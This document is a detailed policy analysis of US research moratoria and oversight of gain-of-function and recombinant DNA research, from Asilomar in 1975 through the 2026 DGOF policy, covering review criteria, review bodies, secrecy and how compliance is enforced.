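The NSABB delivered its report 19 months after the pause began, and the pause lasted another 19 months. The second half was therefore not spent gathering evidence. It is also harder to excuse, because OSTP followed the board's approach closely, as Epstein shows, and the department then adopted OSTP's definition and principles almost unchanged.

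The pause lasted longer partly because the rules were drafted in two stages. OSTP's guidance set out what a department's review procedure must contain, and each department could resume funding only when it had written one. OSTP published the guidance 11 days before President Obama left office, which left the next step to an administration that had taken no part in the process. The Department of Health and Human Services had no deadline and took more than 11 months to write its procedure, which CIDRAP describes as six pages long.

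NIH ended the funding pause the same day the framework was issued. Its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) made new and continuing grants available again, subject to the new review. The stopped projects could now apply, but could not simply resume. The two that went through review did so in 2018, so their investigators waited longer than the official 38 months.

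Strictly speaking, the pause ended only for the health department. No other department has issued an equivalent procedure, so the pause remained in effect for the rest, as Epstein points out. This had little practical effect because the health department had funded the research in dispute, but a reader of the 2017 headlines would not have known that other agencies were still under the moratorium.

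Reactions to the end of the moratorium varied. Paul Duprex, who had helped start Scientists for Science, was pleased for colleagues who had spent a great deal of time justifying work that was in limbo. Marc Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward". Tom Inglesby would have preferred to see the framework working before the moratorium ended. That would have been a sensible test but hard to run, because a review procedure needs proposals and the pause had removed the money for them. Officials could have put a few of the stopped projects through the new procedure first, and published what happened, before reopening the field.

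The framework also did not settle how to publish findings that somebody might misuse, the question that had started the dispute in 2011. Michael Osterholm, who had sat on the NSABB during the ferret controversy, told CIDRAP that he was concerned about the research going ahead before officials had solved that problem. The government had nevertheless met its own condition for ending the pause, which required it to adopt a policy but not to address every concern.

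### 2025–26: a suspension that outlasted its replacement policy

President Trump's order gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write a new policy. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would suspend the affected projects "at least until implementation of the new policy". This wording allowed the suspension to continue after the policy was implemented.

In July 2026, the U.S. Government issued the policy and replaced the earlier open-ended wording with two conditions. The suspension would last until departments and agencies had issued their guidance and the new review mechanisms existed. NIH then made a firmer commitment, stating that the suspension "will be lifted" as soon as both were in place.

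The policy sets several deadlines, all counted from the date it was issued. Counting from 20 July, the date on the document, they fall as follows:

- **18 October 2026:** agencies establish the independent review panel (the ITPRB).
- **17 November 2026:** funding agencies issue guidance to research institutions.
- **16 January 2027:** departments issue their own implementation guidance, and universities set up local review committees and written procedures.

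Even these dates are open to argument. Cobb counts the periods from the policy's release, which he dates to 28 July, and that would move each deadline back by eight days. More importantly, the policy sets two deadlines for guidance, 120 days for guidance to institutions and 180 days for departments. The sentence about keeping the suspension in force comes directly after the 180-day deadline, so an agency could keep projects on hold into January 2027 and argue that it was on time.

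It is unclear whether officials met the October and November deadlines. In early September 2026, NIH's main page on the subject, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, still listed all the flagged projects as paused. NIH had other work that autumn, including a draft replacement for the recombinant DNA guidelines, which was open for comment until 19 October. An agency that finishes its guidance on time can still miss the deadline because the White House has to clear each plan.

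Meeting the deadlines would not have restarted any experiments immediately. NIH says that flagged projects can then "be processed" under the policy. For potential DGOF research, that means a full risk assessment by the university, followed by review. If NIH had lifted the suspension on 17 November and every university had sent its paperwork the same day, a panel that used its full 90 days would have answered in mid-February 2027. Universities have until January to set up the committees that must do the paperwork, and the policy does not let a proposal go forward without them.

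A laboratory suspended in the summer of 2025 faces a wait of more than a year and a half before anyone outside NIH examines its case. According to 虎嗅网, the projects still on hold included antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. There was no panel to review such projects, although one might clear each of them in an afternoon.

The 2017 precedent is not encouraging. The health department took more than 11 months to turn a government-wide text into a working procedure, even though the procedure used an existing department and mostly existing definitions. In 2026 the agencies have to build a new panel, with members whose fields range from clinical medicine to law enforcement, and agree on what the policy's vague terms mean. Unlike in 2017, however, they have deadlines, and the administration regards the policy as its own.

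### Drafting rules while the work is stopped

In each of these episodes, researchers waited while someone wrote rules. How long they waited depended heavily on who was writing the rules, where the rules were debated, and what would happen if the rules were late.

In 1975 the organisers of the Asilomar conference drafted the text themselves, and they finished because they were meeting in person with the people who would have to accept it. During the 2014 pause the work passed from the NSABB to OSTP to the health department, and each could begin only when the previous one had finished. No single official was responsible for the end date. The 2025 order named the responsible officials and gave them a deadline, which they missed by more than ten months, and nothing in the order changed as a result. Naming a drafter helps, but apparently not much if the drafter faces no consequences for being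 late.

It also matters who is affected by delay. Berg's committee and the influenza researchers had stopped their own work, so each additional month held up their own research. This gave them a reason to end the pause, perhaps too easily, as Kennedy suspected. Federal officials lose very little when a pause continues, and may even prefer it, because nobody can blame them for an accident in an experiment that wasn't done. Since each arrangement has its own bias, a sensible design would have the drafters answer to a forum that includes both the researchers who are waiting and people who would rather they did not resume. The National Academies symposia brought the two sides together, but they could only discuss the policy, and nobody held a comparable meeting while the department was writing its framework in 2017.

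The pauses also differed in whether they ended by default. The researchers' 60-day pause in 2012 would have expired automatically, but they chose to extend it. Both federal pauses continued until officials acted. Either default can be exploited. Researchers who dislike the proposed controls can wait for a pause to expire, and a dangerous experiment may begin because a committee was slow. If the pause continues automatically, people who want a permanent ban can get one by never finishing the rules, without having to defend it.

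A third default, modeled on Asilomar, is to fall back on provisional rules. The riskiest experiments stay on hold and the others resume under strict conditions while the final rules are drafted. This works only if somebody has written an interim text before time runs out. In 2014 officials had the previous year's H5N1 framework, which covered only two flu strains but could have served as a model for the others. In 2025 they had the finished 2024 policy, which was a day away from taking effect. The Trump administration considered American oversight too weak, so it would not have accepted that policy as final. But it could have kept the experiments it feared most on hold and sent the tuberculosis studies through the 2024 review while it wrote its own policy.

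## What the standing review bodies examine and decide

In the United States, two kinds of committee apply the rules that end a research pause. Those that grew out of Asilomar decide how carefully a laboratory must handle an experiment, and those that grew out of the H5N1 dispute decide whether the government should fund it.

### Recombinant DNA: local committees and tiers of approval

NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974, the year Berg's group asked for such a body. The committee's 1976 guidelines required institutions that NIH funded for recombinant DNA research to set up institutional biosafety committees, or IBCs (Resnik 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). An IBC needs at least five members with suitable expertise, at least two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. The RAC advised NIH on the rules and the hardest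 cases, while IBCs handled routine work. In 2019 NIH ended the RAC's reviews of individual projects, renamed it, and broadened its advisory role.

An investigator submits a planned experiment to the IBC, which first considers the organism. The NIH Guidelines sort organisms into four risk groups, summarised by the Congressional Research Service. Agents in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults, and those in Risk Group 2 rarely cause serious disease. Agents in Risk Groups 3 and 4 can kill. Doctors may have a treatment or vaccine for Group 3 agents but usually have none for Group 4 agents.

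The committee then considers containment, which has four biosafety levels. Resnik gives tuberculosis as an example for level 3 and Ebola virus for level 4, where staff may wear air-supplied suits. The level often matches the risk group, but a genetic change or an unusual procedure can justify a different level.

The Guidelines also set tiers of approval:

- The NIH director and the IBC must both approve an experiment that gives a microbe drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if the resistance could make a disease harder to control.
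- NIH staff and the IBC must both approve work with genes for the most potent toxins.
- The IBC alone approves most other work with pathogens, and trials that put recombinant material into people.
- For some lower-risk work, including certain experiments with modified plants, the investigator only has to notify the IBC.
- The safest experiments are exempt.

GAO found that the IBCs at NIH, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check whether researchers have identified the right containment and whether their facilities, practices and training match it. The committees withhold approval until researchers address any concerns. A university's IBC can also block NIH funding, since NIH officials told GAO they would not fund a proposal the committee had rejected.

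An IBC does not usually decide whether an experiment is worth doing. NIH's peer reviewers judge scientific merit, and they can recommend against funding a project that would endanger the public. This division of labour works well when an escape would harm few people, because good containment then removes most of the risk. If a virus could start a pandemic, even a small remaining chance of escape may be too much, and somebody has to decide whether the knowledge justifies that risk.

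NIH's August 2026 draft policy would keep local review but reduce the effort spent on safe work. The whole committee must currently approve a project, but NIH proposes letting one or a few members approve specified low-risk classes, such as work with well-characterised cell lines. IBCs, which now need NIH's permission every time they lower containment, would need it only for Risk Group 3 and 4 agents for which NIH had not already approved lower containment. In return, each institution would have to obtain NIH's approval every four years for a written assurance that it will comply.

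### The seven criteria of 2013

With its H5N1 framework of February 2013, the health department began deciding whether certain experiments should receive money at all. If a proposal fell under the framework, officials above the agency that wanted to fund it had to confirm that it met seven criteria. Epstein sets them out:

1. A natural evolutionary process could produce the virus.
2. The research addresses a question of high significance to public health.
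3. No feasible method could address the same question with less risk.
4. The laboratory can manage the safety risks to its workers and the public.
5. It can also manage the risk of theft or misuse.
6. The researchers expect to share the information broadly, so that global health benefits.
7. The type of funding allows officials to oversee the work and how researchers communicate it.

A proposal had to meet all seven criteria. The department also drew on specialists in law, national security and vaccine development, and compared the proposal with its other H5N1 research. The agency could not fund a project that was refused, and was not obliged to fund one that was approved.

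Epstein considers the first criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it rules out pathogens that somebody has simply dreamed up. A virus that nature is very unlikely to produce could still escape from the laboratory that made it, but research on it would offer little protection, because the laboratory would be the only likely source of the disease.

The criterion can be defended, but it is hard to apply. Virologists did the ferret experiments partly to find out whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, so a reviewer would have had to answer much of that question before the experiments began. Critics of those studies also doubted that wild viruses would acquire the same changes. The word "could" also makes the criterion easy to meet, since evolution could produce many viruses that it probably never will.

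None of the department's seven criteria required a project's benefits to exceed its risks. In the accompanying text, the department told reviewers to consider whether the risks were greater, but a project could not formally fail on that ground alone.

### Review by the health department under P3CO

The P3CO framework of December 2017 extended this kind of review beyond two strains of bird flu. A funding agency had a proposal reviewed for scientific merit before referring it to the departmental group. The agency then sent the group an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks, and ASPR coordinated the group's review.

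The group applied OSTP's eight criteria, which now included an explicit test of whether the potential benefits to society justified the potential risks, and a requirement that the project be ethically justifiable. Researchers had to be able to respond to accidents and security breaches. They also had to communicate their results "responsibly". The 2013 criteria had expected broad sharing, but OSTP changed this because wide publication can sometimes make misuse easier.

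OSTP also rewrote the natural-origin criterion. The NSABB wanted scientific evidence that the pathogen could arise by natural processes, but OSTP required only that reviewers reasonably judge it "a credible source of a potential future human pandemic". Epstein explains that a future pandemic might come from a pathogen that did not evolve naturally. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, points out that the change could allow funding for research on pathogens that people might engineer. Reviewers still had to reject a pathogen if the case for its danger was purely speculative.

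The department weakened the language around these criteria when it adopted them. OSTP had written that a project should satisfy every principle, while the department wrote that its reviewers would "consider" the criteria along with other relevant factors. A reviewer could have excused a weak answer on one criterion because of a strong answer on another, though Epstein does not know whether any reviewer did.

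The four projects that went through the review fared as follows:

- The group accepted the two flu projects left over from the 2014 pause but recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and ASPR's *Research Reviews* notes that these changes became conditions of the awards.
- A project from 2019 received money only for the parts that did not involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.
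- A project from 2024 consisted mainly of work with such pathogens, and the department did not approve it.

None of the four projects the group reviewed passed unchanged, but that is too few to show how strictly it would have treated a larger number.

### The two categories of 2024, and a missing criterion

Under the 2024 policy, investigators and their institution's review committee (the institutional review entity) would first identify and assess covered work. The funding agency would make the final decision on Category 1 research (DURC), but its parent department would also have to review Category 2 projects (PEPPs). The policy required agencies to let law enforcement and intelligence officials share relevant information, whereas the health department's 2017 framework allowed but did not require other agencies to take part.

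Epstein thinks the policy improved on its predecessors in several ways, including by binding the entire government and removing doubt about whether the criteria were mandatory. But OSTP kept seven of the eight criteria almost word for word and dropped the one that required a credible source of a future pandemic.

Epstein acknowledges that the omission might have made no difference, because research on an implausible pathogen has little expected benefit and should fail the risk-benefit test anyway. But researchers could argue that fundamental knowledge may one day help stop some other pandemic. Nobody can put an upper limit on the value of knowledge, so this argument could justify almost any risk. Epstein accepts it for ordinary basic research, where a disappointing project wastes only money and effort, but not for research that could cause a pandemic. He also worries that observers will suspect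 an agency of removing the criterion because it obstructed experiments the agency wanted.

Epstein's objection to dropping the criterion seems right, at least for the 2017 version. One reason to drop it is that defence researchers might need to study a pathogen that an enemy could build, but the 2017 wording already allowed for engineered threats. Another is that forecasts of evolution are uncertain, but reviewers can still argue about plausibility from evidence, which they cannot do for unlimited future benefits.

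The people who would have done the local reviews had more immediate complaints. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but said that agencies had not explained what a risk mitigation plan should contain or what inspections would involve. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. The organisers invited the participants, and agencies still had seven months to publish more guidance, so the workshop is better evidence that practitioners were confused than that the policy would have failed. The policy never took effect, so nobody learned whether the confusion would have cleared.

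### The chain of review in the 2026 policy

In July 2026 the U.S. Government replaced departmental review with a longer chain:

1. The investigator decides whether a proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research and confirms that decision in a signed attestation. If it may be either, the investigator and the university's institutional review entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying.
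2. The review entity has at least five members who know enough life science to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. A separate university official certifies that every federal application is accurate and truthful.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal that it may fund, and looks for covered work that applicants have missed. For potential DGOF research, it asks the investigator and the review entity for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
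4. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for the whole government, studies these documents and sends the agency a recommendation.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the investigator and the review entity must accept the conditions, and the review entity checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

The panel's 90-day target starts only when it receives the documents. A university that has never written a full risk-benefit assessment could easily spend 90 days preparing them. Projects that have already passed review must stop if their risks increase. An investigator whose project may have become DGOF research must report it within 24 hours.

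It is unclear whether the ITPRB's recommendations bind funding agencies. The board makes a "final recommendation" to inform the agency's decision, and potential DGOF research becomes eligible for funding "following review and recommendation". The policy does not plainly forbid an agency to ignore a negative recommendation, though an agency that did so would struggle to show that the project was not DGOF research. A departmental refusal under the 2013 framework or OSTP's 2017 guidance, by contrast, was binding. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 that would create a research security board with the final say over funding for such research.

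### From weighing a project to certifying it

Under the earlier frameworks, reviewers could approve an experiment they considered dangerous if they judged that its benefits justified the risks. The 2026 policy removes that option for DGOF research. The panel's main task is to make sure that a project is not in the prohibited class.

Under P3CO, a risk mitigation plan described how to do risky work more safely. A plan must now include whatever changes to the experiment will ensure that no DGOF research takes place. Under the U.S. Government's definition, the plan also must not be a way to allow DGOF or potential DGOF research. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out the projects for which the policy requires a plan, so the agencies will need to explain it.

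The policy's supporters prefer a fixed category. In an article quoted by Nextgov, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya named as the policy's first principle "that there are categories of research too risky to pursue". On this view, officials have already weighed the benefits and risks of the entire class, so an applicant should not be able to reopen the question by promising a vaccine. A fixed category answers Epstein's worry about unlimited benefits more firmly than the natural-origin criterion did. It should also make responsibility clearer, because the investigator, the university and the agency must each confirm that the project is outside the class.

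The drawback is that the outcome then depends on how the class is defined. Applicants cannot defend a project inside the class by arguing that it is valuable, so they have a strong incentive to dispute the definition. Outside the class, the policy gives reviewers less guidance than its predecessors did. It requires them to examine a risk-benefit assessment but does not state what balance of risks and benefits a project must show in an ordinary review. It leaves the ITPRB to write its own criteria.

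| What reviewers consider | H5N1 framework, 2013 | P3CO framework, 2017 | DURC/PEPP policy, 2024 (Category 2) | DGOF policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pathogen plausible? | Nature could produce it | Credible source of a future pandemic | No criterion | No criterion stated |
| Do benefits justify risks? | Considered, but not a criterion | Required | Required | Assessment required, no threshold for ordinary reviews |
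| Are there safer alternatives? | None for the same question | None equally effective for the same question | Same as 2017 | No criterion stated |
| Is the laboratory safe and secure? | Risks manageable | Investigator and institution capable and committed | Same as 2017 | Safeguards in a plan that prevents DGOF research |
| How will researchers share results? | Broadly | Responsibly | Responsibly | Controls on sharing, as part of the plan |
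| Is the project ethical? | No criterion | Required | Required | No criterion stated, but the panel includes ethics experts |

### One proposal under four procedures

Suppose a university asks NIH to fund a project expected to make an H5N1 virus spread easily through the air among mammals, and probably among people, without becoming less deadly. All four policies cover the project, but the outcome depends on which one is in force and, in some years, on whether such a virus could arise naturally.

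| Procedure | Who reviews above the agency | Nature could plausibly produce the virus | Nature almost certainly could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Health department | Eligible if it meets the other six criteria | Refused |
| 2017 | Health department | Eligible if it meets the other seven criteria | Refused, unless reviewers see another credible source |
| 2024 | Health department | Eligible if it meets all seven criteria | Eligible on the same terms |
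| 2026 | ITPRB | Barred | Barred |

The 2013 reviewers would have had to reject a project to create a virus that was unlikely to arise naturally, even if the science impressed them. The 2017 reviewers would also have considered whether somebody might build such a virus. Under the 2024 policy, the virus's implausibility would not have ruled out the project, and the applicants could have justified it by the knowledge it might produce.

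In 2026 the project fails because it aims to increase transmissibility and could do serious harm to society. The plausibility of the virus and the quality of the laboratory no longer matter. The university could redesign the project so that it no longer aimed to produce such a virus. If the new version might still produce one, it would be potential DGOF research and would go to the ITPRB. The government would then be paying for a different experiment, perhaps a less informative one. That may be the right result, but reviewers can reach it without comparing the two experiments.

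### How well reviewers consider alternatives

The philosopher Evans thinks that the earlier frameworks also handled this comparison badly. The P3CO reviewers had to find that no feasible, equally effective and safer method could "address the same question". Evans argues that almost any experiment can pass this test, because changing the method usually changes the question too. For example, an experiment on a single viral protein might show how a virus could start to infect people, but it does not answer exactly the same question as an experiment with the live virus.

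Evans proposes comparing experiments by the public health goals they serve. The Gryphon assessment supports this approach. Its analysts found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for nine of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research, and for three of 13 in coronavirus research. Researchers could therefore pursue most of the goals in other ways, even if they could not address the identical question.

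Evans also argues that it is not enough for a project's benefits to exceed its risks, because a safer project may have a greater net benefit. Suppose that an experiment has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. Its expected net benefit is 9 million lives minus 100,000, or 8.9 million. An alternative with the same probabilities might save 9.9 million people and risk 10 million deaths. Its expected net benefit is 8.91 million lives minus 1,000, or 8.909 million. The second experiment's expected vaccine benefit is slightly smaller, but its net benefit is about 9,000 lives greater.

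The numbers are invented, and real reviewers would not have such exact probabilities. But the example shows how a project can pass a test of benefits against risks and still be a worse choice than an alternative. A reviewer who rejects alternatives for answering a slightly different question would never compare the two.

Defenders of gain-of-function research reply that only an experiment with the actual virus can prove what it can do. They also value scientists' freedom to choose their questions. Evans answers that funders already choose among questions. Evans adds that supporters usually justify this research by its benefits for vaccines and surveillance, which other experiments may also provide. This answer is strong when the research is publicly funded, but weaker when a safer method gives only suggestive evidence, since health officials may need to know whether a particular virus can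 spread before they act.

The published P3CO record fits Evans's worry. ASPR's page repeats the criterion's wording in reporting that, for both flu projects in 2018, the group found no feasible, equally effective and less risky way to address the same question. The group may have searched carefully, but without the assessments outsiders cannot tell whether it considered experiments that addressed a different question but served the same purpose.

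Evans suggests that agencies should either compare each experiment's risks and benefits with those of its alternatives, or fund studies that rank experiments by risk and show when each is justified. Reviewers could then use these studies much as judges use earlier cases. The 2024 policy kept the "same question" wording. The 2026 policy has no criterion on alternatives, although the ITPRB could add one when it writes its procedures.

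### Independence, expertise and secrecy

Under the 2013 and 2017 frameworks, officials moved the final review from NIH, the funding agency, up to the health department to reduce conflicts of interest. NIH had chosen the projects and might want to defend them. But the department oversees NIH and shares its interest in a successful research programme, so it was only modestly more independent. GAO looks for a reviewer that is "structurally distinct and separate" from those it oversees, has expertise, is transparent, can review compliance and has the authority to enforce it. GAO found in 2023 that the P3CO framework did not fully meet these standards.

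The ITPRB should be less tied to any one agency, because it serves the entire government. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up, and the policy allows officials to serve alongside outside experts. Its independence will depend on how many members come from the agencies whose projects it reviews, and on whether it writes its criteria without direction from those agencies.

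On paper, the panel has an impressive range of expertise, including cybersecurity and ethics. A university's review entity has to examine effects on society, such as economic damage, but needs expertise only in the life sciences. The university is encouraged, but not required, to include local residents. Gillum and colleagues cite research in which senior, high-status investigators often resisted safety requirements. A small committee of colleagues could find it hard to challenge such investigators.

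Outsiders could not judge the P3CO group's expertise. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* quotes the GAO's complaint that "little is known about the composition" of the group. The NSABB's *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis* (2023), an English text that a website reposted under a French title, says the group appeared to have the right expertise. The board also thought the closed process allowed open discussion and protected sensitive information, but it agreed with the GAO that the public needed to see more.

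The health department did not release the group's assessments or say how many proposals applicants had withdrawn after referral. It told the Congressional Research Service that confidentiality allows candid criticism of individual proposals. A published assessment could also describe a dangerous method, let a rival take an unfunded idea, or damage the reputation of a scientist whose proposal failed.

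These are good reasons to withhold a proposal's technical details, but they do not explain why the department kept the reviewers' fields of expertise secret or did not say how the reviewers had applied the criteria. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department disclose both, leaving out sensitive information (Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* summarises the recommendations). The department had not acted on this by December 2025.

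The argument that privacy encourages candour is also weaker than it looks. NIAID's staff discussed the EcoHealth grant privately, in emails that U.S. Right to Know later obtained, and were still not critical. They were an informal group, though, so their emails are imperfect evidence about the P3CO reviewers.

GAO's 2026 report found that agencies already collect much of the information the public lacks. In December 2024, the health department's agencies reported the outcomes of their DURC reviews and the measures taken to reduce risk to a White House adviser. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because they were not required to. Officials at the CDC and ASPR supported releasing totals, including the number of projects agencies had turned down because of risk. The government already publishes each year how many restricted experiments with especially dangerous pathogens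 it approved and denied.

The 2026 policy requires the ITPRB to name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. The ITPRB does not have to give its reasons, so the report could be a useful account of difficult cases or a short table of totals. Local review entities do not have to publish their discussions.

Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of their IBC meetings, and its draft policy would set a standard format for them. A resident near a university can therefore read how the IBC assessed an ordinary gene-cloning project. Two members of that committee must come from outside the university. If the same university proposes potential DGOF research, the entity that reviews it can meet without any outside member, and the resident may learn of the project only from a line in the ITPRB's annual report.

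## Whether compliance could be checked

The review bodies depend largely on what researchers tell them. Someone who ignored a pause was unlikely to report it, so a breach had to be discovered in some other way, perhaps through a colleague, a published paper, a reporter or an inspector, though most of the pauses had no inspectors.

### Pauses that relied on colleagues

The scientists who deferred their experiments in 1974 mostly knew one another. Few groups could join DNA from different sources, and their members met often and shared materials. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, shows how quickly the news spread. Daniel Nathans outlined the coming recommendations at a workshop in Ghent in May, two months before the Berg letter appeared, and the audience generally agreed. David Baltimore did the same at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, that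 began a few days later. Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, who attended and hoped to use the technique, promptly wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization to ask for safety advice and special laboratories, and ten colleagues in Western Europe and Israel also signed the letter.

In a field this small, colleagues might well have noticed a breach. Publication was another check, because academics gain little from experiments they don't publish, and an early 1975 paper on a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach. But a researcher could have done the work quietly and published later, since the pause lasted only seven months and papers don't usually give the dates of experiments.

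The direct evidence of compliance is thin. The National Library of Medicine's statement that everyone observed the moratorium probably comes from Berg himself, since the library's history accompanies its collection of his papers and repeats the phrase "universally observed" from Berg (1995). Berg was well placed to hear of a breach among his colleagues, but he could not have known about secret work, for instance in the Soviet weapons programme.

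The influenza pause of 2012 involved an even smaller group. Anyone who wanted to repeat the ferret studies needed a high-containment laboratory and usually a public funder, and the leading scientists in the field had signed the pledge. No breach became publicly known. But the signatories had promised to avoid only certain H5N1 experiments, so a visitor who saw staff working with the virus could not easily have told whether the pledge covered the work.

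The lack of reported breaches is weak evidence that researchers complied with either pause. If three laboratories had carried on, each with a one-in-ten chance of being found out, the chance that none would have been discovered is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but without inspections it may have been low. A better reason to believe that most researchers complied is that they had little to gain by cheating, since they expected to resume soon, and would have lost their colleagues' trust if caught breaking the pledge.

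### 2014: an order for some, a request for others

In 2014 the U.S. Government ordered contract work to stop but only asked grant holders to pause. It did not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is legal. The government uses a contract to buy something for itself, and contracts commonly include a clause that lets officials order a temporary halt. A grant supports the recipient's own project. NIH can suspend a grant if the recipient breaks its terms, but these investigators had broken none, and their awards had included no notice of a possible pause.

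NIH usually releases money for a multi-year project one year at a time, so it had more power when a grant's next instalment was due and it could withhold new money from covered experiments. Until then, an investigator who had already received the year's funding could decline the request to pause and lawfully continue. Because this would not have been a breach, officials had no reason to look for offenders.

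Compliance in 2014 is hard to measure. Some investigators, including Ralph Baric, clearly stopped, and their complaints about lost time are good evidence that the pause had an effect. For the rest, NIH relied on conversations with investigators and on annual progress reports. These reports can reveal an experiment only after it has happened, and only once investigators submit them, as EcoHealth's late report later showed. NIH did not publish a list of who had paused.

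### Three breaches of the NIH Guidelines

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 replaced professional agreement with written rules, and within four years three violations had become public. A reporter or an outside group played a large part in exposing each one.

The first case was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers were racing to clone the rat insulin gene. In early 1977 they used a plasmid that NIH's advisory committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material when they realised this. They repeated the work with a certified plasmid and published that version in the spring. The journalist Nicholas Wade revealed the earlier work in *Science* in September. A Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November, but the team kept its funding.

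The danger was small, since NIH certified the first plasmid that summer and it became a standard laboratory tool. But the case showed a weakness in relying on publication to check compliance. The paper described only the permitted experiment, so nobody could have discovered the forbidden one by reading it.

In December 1977 NIH told Charles Thomas, a biochemist at Harvard Medical School, to stop recombinant DNA experiments for which the required approval was not in order. The problem reportedly surfaced after the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The halt continued into 1978 and seems to have been the main sanction. The group could find the problem because the Guidelines, unlike the 1974 moratorium, required a document whose absence outsiders could detect.

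The third case was much more serious because it involved patients. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried to treat two people with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by putting genes into their bone marrow cells. UCLA's committee on human subjects had not approved the treatment, and it rejected his application that same month. Cline had also told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did.

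The *Los Angeles Times* reported the story in October. The treatment had neither helped nor visibly harmed the patients. NIH found that Cline had broken both its rules on human subjects and the Guidelines. He resigned as head of a division at UCLA and lost some of his grants. For three years NIH attached its findings to his new applications, and he needed prior approval for further work with human subjects or recombinant DNA.

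These penalties were heavy for one scientist but had little effect on the institutions. The Guidelines allowed NIH to suspend or end its support for recombinant DNA research across a whole institution, but it used lighter penalties. That was fair in the UCSF and Harvard cases, where nobody had been put at much risk.

Three cases in four years do not show how common lapses were. All of them involved famous universities, and two involved research that reporters were already following. A similar lapse at a less prominent laboratory would have attracted less attention. NIH now requires institutions to report significant problems and violations within 30 days, and it must release incident reports requested under the Freedom of Information Act. This gives outsiders more to examine, but oversight still depends on institutions to notice and report violations.

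### How far a funding condition reaches

NIH can enforce the Guidelines because institutions accept them as a condition of its funding. If a university receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research, all its recombinant DNA work must follow the Guidelines, including projects that a charity or company pays for. A professor therefore cannot avoid review by finding another sponsor while staying at the same university.

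A company that takes no federal money is outside this arrangement. NIH has long invited such companies to comply voluntarily, and some do, but it has no grants to withhold from those that don't. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 was unusual because it covered all recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded it. A state or national legislature could pass a similar law covering a larger area.

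The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is private. The estimate does not measure how much of that work is gain-of-function research, and most work on pathogens does not make them more dangerous. Companies that make vaccines or test drugs have little commercial reason to create a potential pandemic virus and strong reason to fear the liability if one escaped. Private research may therefore include very few dangerous projects, but officials have no routine way to find out.

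The July 2026 policy reaches further into this area than earlier ones. Its definition of a research institution includes companies, so a firm with one federal life-science grant must check all its life-science research against the definitions. It must also report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder each year. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's guide for its clients, Baer (2026) counts this reach among the policy's most consequential features.

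The U.S. Government bars federal money for DGOF research, but it only "strongly" encourages institutions to develop procedures that would prevent the same work under private funding. A university willing to take a considerable political risk could apparently carry out a privately funded DGOF project and comply with the policy by reporting it, so detecting such research would not necessarily stop it. Baer also asks how the rules will apply to affiliated hospitals, joint ventures and separately incorporated research foundations. If agencies treat each as its own institution, a university could avoid even the duty to report by moving a project to an affiliate that takes no federal money.

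The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, with a warning that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for funding later. That warning may influence a start-up that hopes for a grant, but not an established company that wants none. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute, and officials plan to explore options for private work. 虎嗅网 reports that Congress would have to approve any new law.

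### Inspection with the force of law

Federal law already controls a limited list of organisms and toxins, regardless of who pays for the research. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, grew out of a 1996 law on shipments of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possesses a listed agent. The rules apply to universities, companies and government laboratories.

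A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Inspectors, who sometimes come without notice, check security, containment, training and records. The laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately. Some experiments, such as certain work on drug resistance, need approval in advance. The statute sets civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Someone who knowingly holds a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

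| | Funding conditions | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Institutions that take the money | Anyone who holds a listed agent |
| What brings a laboratory to officials' notice | A grant application | Registration |
| Main check | Documents and self-reports | Documents and visits |
| Strongest penalty | Loss of funding, with fraud liability for false statements | Fines and prison |
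| Main gap | Privately funded institutions | Agents that are not on the list |

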